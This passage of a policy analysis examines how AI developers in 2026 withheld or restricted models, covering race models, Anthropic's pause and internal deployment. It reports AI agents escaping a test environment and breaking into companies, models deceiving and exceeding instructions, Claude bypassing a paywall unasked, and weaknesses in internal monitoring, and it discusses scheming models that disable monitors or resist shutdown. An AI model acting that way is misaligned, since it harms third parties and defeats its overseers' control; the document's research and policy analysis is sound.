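The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. One likely reason is that exploiting software depends largely on understanding programs, and Moonshot was training the model to program better. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the cuts presumably left K3's existing knowledge intact. Removal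 may work better for skills that depend more on specialised facts, as parts of biology do, but Kimi's scores provide no evidence about that.

Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut build would have raised the best open score by about five points, while the released one did not raise it. The marginal risk on this test was therefore low compared with other open models, but high compared with Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released only months before.

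The protection may also be temporary. Someone with enough computing power and suitable material could restore the skill by training the model further, and the uncut build shows that the same base model can reach 90.5%. The model has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so retraining it would be expensive for a small gang but affordable for a state. A better measure of the protection would be the score after an expert had tried to restore the skill, which is how OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss. Outsiders can run that experiment on the published weights, but they can't check the 90.5% score without the uncut build.

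Removing a dangerous capability from a model spares users false alarms and monitoring, but it denies the capability to defenders as well as attackers. A hospital's security team that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the same weakened version as everyone else and can't unlock the missing capability by verifying its identity. Only Moonshot can have the stronger version, if it kept a copy.

| Restriction | Misuse prevented | How it fails | Who bears the cost | Who gains control |
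|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full withholding | Nearly all outside misuse of that model | Theft, or a rival's equal model | Everyone outside the developer | The developer, as sole user |
| Vetted access | Misuse by people the gatekeeper turns away | Stolen accounts, dishonest members | Honest people who fail the check or never apply | The gatekeeper, who chooses the users |
| Blocked functions | Requests the classifiers catch, on hosted models only | Jailbreaks | Security and biology workers, and users whose data the host keeps | The host, which can change the blocks at any time |
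| Training-data removal | Part of the skill, even after download | Retraining, or related skills that remain | Defenders who use the model | The developer until release, then whoever can retrain it |

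## What one developer's restraint changes

Every restriction described so far binds only the developer that adopts it. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but not what OpenAI, Google or Z.ai would sell a month later. The effect of a restriction on society's safety therefore depends partly on other developers, who may undo it or add to it.

### Five effects of holding back

One developer's restraint directly leaves the public with one fewer dangerous model. This lowers risk only if the people who would misuse the model cannot get another that is nearly as capable, and if safeguards on a public version would not have stopped them.

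Replacement works against the direct effect. A rival offers an equal model, and honest customers and criminals both move to it. For this to happen, a rival must have the capability or be close to it, and must be willing to release it. The danger must also be one that users seek out. A criminal who can't get one hacking tool will look for another, but users don't look for another model that deceives them. If a developer withholds a model because it deceives users, and customers switch to a more honest one, the risk falls even though a rival has replaced the withheld model.

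Restraint can also slow down or speed up the race. When a leading developer slows down, rivals may feel less pressure to cut corners, provided they know about the slowdown and fear accidents themselves. They may instead see a chance to overtake. Withholding a finished model affects the pace only if it changes how fast someone builds the next one, and Anthropic continued to build models.

Other developers may copy the restraint until it becomes a norm, but only if they see it, believe the reason given for it and are in a position to do the same.

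Finally, when Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, it revealed to rivals and attackers that such a model was possible. This speeds them up only if they did not already know it and can act on it. Defenders and governments learned it too, and would have been worse off if Anthropic had said nothing.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the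 enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

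s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en

More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter.

Knowledge makes things worse. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones take risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

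| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Reducing enmity (e) to 0.5 lowers the risk for five teams that know nothing from 60% to 20%. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

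The paper does not work out what one team's restraint achieves, but the same rules can be used to do so. When two teams know nobody's capability, with μ = 1 and e = 1, each settles on s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team switches to complete safety and its rival doesn't notice, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the risk falls only to 44%. If the rival does notice, it can be more careful and still probably win, so its best choice becomes s = 0.82, and the risk falls to 12%. The careful team's chance of winning without a disaster also rises, from 25% to 33%. Most of the benefit comes from the rival's response, so restraint in this model achieves far more when rivals can see and believe it.

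That result holds only if the rival fears a disaster as much as losing. A company that thinks its own AI model is harmless has no reason to respond. The theoretical model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few months. And it fits a pause in development better than a restriction on access. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview, but this did not reduce its score as the theoretical model defines it.

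Later work complicates the finding about knowledge. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds two opposing effects when rivals learn each other's capabilities. They may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy may thus keep some firms from racing but make it harder for firms that are trying to slow down together.

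A little experimental evidence shows how people respond. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind, whose risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unsafe choices came partly from early habit, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. This gives some support to the idea that a leader who slows down can ease the pressure on a rival. But the participants risked only their own payoffs and were not companies with investors.

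### One release is enough

Any one developer can release a capability, so withholding it requires all of them to hold back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several agents who want only the common good can each take the same action, and each judges separately whether the action would serve it. If they all follow their own judgement, somebody acts more often than is best, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

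Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of judging a model safe and releasing it. All five hold back with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one releases is 67%. If one of the five promises never to release, that chance is still 59%. Reducing it to 20% would require each developer to cut its own chance of releasing to 4.4%.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compared the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. A developer about to release a model that four others have withheld could likewise ask what they noticed. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that agents who reason this way largely escape the unilateralist's curse, so the curse is not a flaw in all independent action. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*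 goes further and defends acting alone. On that view, a lone release might give thousands of defenders a tool that four overcautious companies had kept from them.

The 67% figure rests on assumptions that fail in practice, and correcting them could raise or lower it. Developers want profits as well as the common good, which could push each one's chance of releasing far above 20%. Their judgements are not independent, since they use many of the same benchmarks and the same government institutes test their models. If all five always agreed, the chance of any release would be 20%. One release also makes the next more likely, because some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards once a rival has done so.

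Developers also don't have the same model at the same time, and some releases are more dangerous than others. Four companies selling hosted models with classifiers may add less risk than one that publishes its weights. Developers also face the decision again with every new model. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of releasing each model, the chance of at least one release across two successive models is 89%.

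### GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after Mythos

On 14 April 2026, seven days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presented it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos, and Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, thought it looked like one. If it was, OpenAI copied Anthropic very quickly.

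OpenAI's April announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), does not mention Mythos. The model belonged to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI had started in February. Anthropic's example may have influenced the date of the announcement, but it can't have inspired the programme.

GPT-5.4-Cyber was also a different kind of restriction, so the episode is weak evidence of a norm. The public already had GPT-5.4, and OpenAI was giving some people a version that refused less and could examine compiled programs without their source code, whereas Anthropic was keeping a new model from nearly everyone. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic came close to doing that with Glasswing, for which it chose about fifty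 organisations.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview in hacking, before the end of April. OpenAI must have been training the model before Anthropic's announcement, so the company probably learned little from the announcement that it could use in time. The release is therefore better evidence that rivals can replace a withheld model than that the announcement helped them build one.

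### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. On 28 August, it restarted the large run it had paused. Meanwhile, it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because, as it told Axios on 7 August, it "cannot rule out" that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems on its own.

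Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the pause on 18 August, four days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made one unnecessary. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), selected organisations got the model first and paying customers were to follow within days, but its strongest hacking functions remained limited to a small group of testers.

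On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI therefore withheld the model more because of its own behaviour than because of what criminals might do with it.

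Withholding Astra 6.1 left a model with similar faults on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute reported the same day that this model, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the finding and notes that some OpenAI users reacted to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also feared that trailing companies, such as Google and Meta, would now rush out their latest models.

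Rivals did release several models in the following weeks. Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October, according to its announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a general index of AI ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that only selected users could use the model at the time. Google soon lifted that restriction.

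OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis ranked it behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore delayed OpenAI by at most about seven weeks, and perhaps much less, depending on when in October that model would have launched.

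These releases fit Jackson's forecast but don't confirm it. Developers usually need months to train and test a large model, so Meta, Moonshot and Google had probably started theirs long before OpenAI stepped back. There is no sign that OpenAI's decision made any developer wait or speed up. Customers who wanted a highly capable model could soon get one elsewhere, but a general ability index can't show whether that model deceived them less.

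Gemini 4 Carbon's preview suggests that one part of Anthropic's approach was spreading. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, and Z.ai had let security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing the weights. But these waits lasted days or weeks, too short for most of the repairs that Project Glasswing aimed at. Google and OpenAI also had other reasons to hold their models back, because previews help developers find bugs and attract publicity, and in 2026 the US government was reviewing models before release.

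### The promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic had promised restraint whatever its rivals did. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic first gave its own staff access to an early Mythos Preview on the same day, though the timing may be a coincidence.

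Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by pointing to the total risk from all developers. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the others would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

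In an accompanying explanation, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some protections were more than one company could provide alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

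Anthropic's new policy makes its restraint depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a rival whose protections are weak, which is the situation the company gave as its reason for the change. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which case applies.

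Anthropic's argument assumes that rivals would replace most of what it withheld and that few would copy its restraint. Many in the industry share that view. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no company could slow down alone. In the prisoner's dilemma its title refers to, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if none raced.

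*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does, because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. The earlier two-team example supports this objection, since the careful team gained once its rival could see what it was doing. Conditional promises can't produce that gain if every company waits for proof that the others are safe.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the idea influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Other developers may also have followed Anthropic's retreat from that policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

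The dispute grew on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised, says Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center cited the dropped commitments to pause. By 24 November the statement had over 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

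The statement's signatories give reasons to distrust Anthropic's promises, but they do not argue that a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the world safer. They were very unlikely to agree on that, since they include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had therefore tried to get companies to compete on safety. But Amodei had come to think this was not enough, and he called for slower progress across the industry.

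Amodei went further on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back.

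The pause addresses part of the criticism, because Anthropic was now doing alone something it had refused in February to promise. But the company can reverse the pause, which covers only release, whereas the old commitment also covered development. The pause also put relatively little financial strain on Anthropic, which already had one of the two top-ranked models on sale and had just raised more than $81 billion.

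### Commercial motives

A developer can also benefit from its own restraint. Calling a model too dangerous to sell draws attention to the model's power. Withholding it can save scarce computing capacity and keeps competitors from copying its answers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that bound everyone could preserve that lead.

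These motives can coexist with a concern for safety, but they predict different behaviour. If marketing were the main reason, outside tests should find the claimed danger exaggerated. Tests of Mythos Preview only partly did. Epoch AI confirmed a large advance in building attacks, but a much less certain one in finding flaws. A marketing ploy should also bring in more than it costs. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, and Jackson points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of danger, so hype is a poor explanation of the decision. OpenAI may have had a simpler commercial reason, since a model that deceives its customers is a bad product.

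A developer short of computing power would probably ration use by price or quota and relax the limits when it gained capacity. It would have little reason to choose customers by industry. But Anthropic chose its partners by the software they maintained, and gave them free credits. In June it sold Fable 5 to everyone while blocking the hacking functions of the same underlying model. A shortage of computing power could not explain that block, though it may have contributed to the decision in April, when no public version existed.

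Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own AI models, were among Glasswing's first partners, although their contracts limited them to security work. Their inclusion is evidence against copying as the main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, because a developer trying to prevent copying should exclude its competitors. However, the hidden safeguard that Anthropic put into Fable 5 in June was aimed at people building competing models, which suggests that Anthropic does want to prevent copying. Even in that case, the motive overlaps with safety, because a copied model might lack the original's safeguards.

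Better evidence would come from inside the companies. An auditor could compare the minutes of a release decision with the capacity forecasts and sales plans from the same week, and check whether the company had written down in advance what would end the restriction. Outsiders can watch what a company does once the capability it called dangerous is available elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 at network attacks since November. If Anthropic keeps blocking those skills, it may be judging risk against a fixed baseline, or it may have reasons it has not given. A published condition for lifting the block would help show which.

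Motive matters most for the norm effect, because rivals that see a restriction as a sales tactic have no safety reason to copy it. They might still copy it if it attracts customers, and Amodei's idea of competing on safety relies on their doing so.

### Which effects the record shows

The evidence best supports the view that when one developer holds back a model, others soon release a comparable one. A rival's model came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks, and an open-weight model followed within about seven months. In autumn, Google had the top-ranked model a month after OpenAI shelved its own. Restraint had a direct but temporary effect, and nobody has measured how much harm it prevented.

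Other developers have adopted weaker forms of Anthropic's restraint. Published safety frameworks became common after 2023, and brief previews for selected users became common after April 2026, but no rival is known to have withheld a model for months because Anthropic did. Pressures that developers shared, including pressure from Washington and the summer's security incidents, could explain much of the similarity in their behavior.

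How one developer's restraint affects the pace of the race is still conjecture. OpenAI paused in August after its own security failure, and Anthropic carried on. On the information effect, Axios reports that the Mythos announcement pushed the US government into acting as a gatekeeper, but there is no direct evidence that the announcement helped rivals or attackers catch up.

Anthropic's pause of 30 November is the best test so far of how one developer's restraint affects the pace of development and whether rivals imitate it. The company was in a leading position and announced the pause publicly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written two days later, says that OpenAI also wants to pace development. If OpenAI and Google now delay models they could sell, and cite Anthropic's pause as a reason, the case for unilateral restraint will be much stronger than it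 was in February.

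## Unreleased models inside the developer and what outsiders can see of them

Anthropic's pause of 30 November covers the release of new models but not their use by its own staff. Its employees worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. Restricting access therefore does not remove the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions during internal use, or that it will help the developer build stronger models faster.

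### How a model that stays inside can do harm

A year before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* for governing how developers use their own models internally. They expected developers to keep more of their best models to themselves and to run them with weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public versions. If such a model had goals its developer did not intend, it could do a lot of damage before anyone outside noticed.

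Selling a model earns money but also lets competitors use it. Once a model can do part of the work of AI researchers, a developer's scarcest staff, it may be worth more kept in-house. In 2025 Stix and colleagues had only scattered evidence that developers were doing this, such as OpenAI using GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a clearer case, an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead. Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic had not released it, suggesting that it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous, or too useful to rivals.

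*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read the company's code, change it and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Stix and colleagues expected safeguards to be weaker on internal models than on public ones, because safeguards tend to make a model less useful and a failure in front of employees harms a company less than one in front of customers. They conceded that this was speculative, since companies published almost nothing about their practices.

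The premise about unintended goals is the most disputed. A model is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developer intended, for example because training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Nearly any long task is also easier with more computing power and no interruptions, so a model trained on such tasks may learn to gather resources and resist shutdown. Researchers say a model is scheming if it hides such goals from its developer. A scheming model that writes training code could disable the software that monitors it, sabotage safety research or pass its goals on to its successor.

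By 2025, researchers had seen models scheme only clumsily and in controlled tests. In 2026, models overstepped their instructions in the real world, but these incidents are not evidence of a hidden plan. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists a milder case, in which Claude, without being asked, bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia during an internal statistics project at Anthropic. Anthropic says Claude did not access individual voter records.

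A developer would notice something worse only if its monitoring worked. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found weaknesses in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

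Weak monitoring matters less if the models are not dangerous, and so far those who have examined them most closely think the danger is small. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and METR (2025) reviewed that argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. That judgement does not cover later models, which may arrive faster than earlier ones did.

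### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Stix and colleagues illustrated the danger of faster research with a calculation. They assumed that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to a third each year, an improvement by a factor of 3. With an AI model doing part of the research, the yearly factor might rise to 9. The time t, in years, that the developer then needs for what used to be a year's progress follows from

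9^t = 3, so t = 1/2

The developer now makes a year's progress in six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate, but only the yearly improvement factor triples, while the pace doubles. Each stronger model can then take over more of the research and speed up work on the next one. Governments and companies that needed a year to prepare for the next step would have half that time, and they might not know it had shortened if the work stayed inside the developer.

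In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic had reached about this pace, though its estimate was for test scores and not for algorithms alone. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

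METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's progress has therefore probably sped up, but the public data leave the amount very uncertain.

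METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would be working at 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". People still direct the loop that Stix and colleagues described.

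Anthropic's estimates of the effect on its staff are higher. Charnock and colleagues cite a fourfold average rise in productivity among employees using Mythos Preview. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Surveys are also a poor measure of these effects. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence of overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of judging such effects.

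Withholding the models did not by itself cause this acceleration, since Anthropic would have used them for research even if it had sold them to everyone. It may have contributed, because Anthropic was short of computing power in April, and computing power that customers don't use is available for research. But a general release would have let rivals use the models for research too, which might have sped up the whole industry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

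### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether those conclusions depended on hidden evidence.

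The reason Anthropic gave is plausible. A detailed account of which methods worked would help competitors catch up, and some of them take fewer precautions. But the missing material also included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A government deciding how quickly to prepare would want to check that conclusion above all, but it can't do so from the public version.

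METR's position was also delicate. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead to it losing access to companies in future. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The public depends on a small group that works inside a company by invitation, though none of this suggests that METR's estimate is wrong.

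An earlier report shows what the public can miss without such a group. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

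The public statement matched the private best estimate, so it was not false. But a factor of 2 was also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which treats progress as dramatically accelerated when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's official review found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed.

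### The scrutiny that comes with release

Once a developer releases a model, it can no longer control who examines the model. Users complain, researchers run tests, journalists investigate and competitors compare it with their own products. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators receive these signals even if the developer tells them nothing, and that companies often fix a problem once it becomes public. For example, what outsiders found in Fable 5's first days led Anthropic to change its safeguards, but nobody outside could have prompted such a change for Model 2.

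Release also makes the pace of progress visible. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady rate with one jump, at Mythos. Adding the unreleased models makes the curve steeper, but only slightly. By Mowshowitz's account, a system card for one of Anthropic's smaller models had already put the acceleration at about 1.7, so the latest internal models raised the estimate by 0.2, well within the margin of error.

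Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how laws deal with internal use. One is scope, because many rules apply when a developer deploys a model or puts it on the market, and a model that only employees use may never reach that point. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would ban deployment without compliance, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so a company that never gave outsiders access could ignore the ban.

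Timing is another gap. A regulator can assess a public product one version at a time, whereas staff can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. The creeping baseline can therefore also occur within a single company. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January and adjusts it daily through February. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to report.

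The third gap is that a regulator has to know a model exists before it can ask for the code and weights, even though it may have the power to demand them.

### What the law now requires

California was the first American state to require safety disclosures from frontier developers, and its law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and a code of practice published that July sets out how signatories can meet them.

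| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025 |
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | General description of the developer's safety process |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

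Both state laws require large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Six weeks of use by Anthropic's staff might count as extensive, or use might count only once a model takes over part of the training work.

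The states use a different trigger for public reports on individual models, which they require once a third party gets access. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing are third parties, so vetted access appears to count as deployment, and a model like Mythos Preview would need a public report. Model 2 would not, as long as only Anthropic used it. A developer can avoid this duty by restricting a model to its own use.

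New York will require large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years, so its regulator will at least know whom to ask. California has no register, but its law protects safety staff who report dangers, which New York's does not. Neither state has an independent way to check the quarterly summaries, and developers don't have to include the underlying test results in them. Congress could override both laws, as the White House was urging it to do in March.

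European law may reach further. Kwon and Casper note that the AI Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, and that building a model into such a system can count as placing the model on the market. Most serious internal use would then fall under the Act. Yet they expect European regulators to receive only the general safety framework for internal models, because the code requires detailed model reports only for models on the market. If building a model into an internal system places it on the market, those reports should be due as well. Developers can choose the reading that suits them until a regulator or court decides.

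### Proposals for disclosure

Charnock and colleagues want to fill the state laws' vague categories with specific questions about what internal models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who supervises them. They would start with four that they think companies can answer at little cost:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how would it respond to them?
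- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

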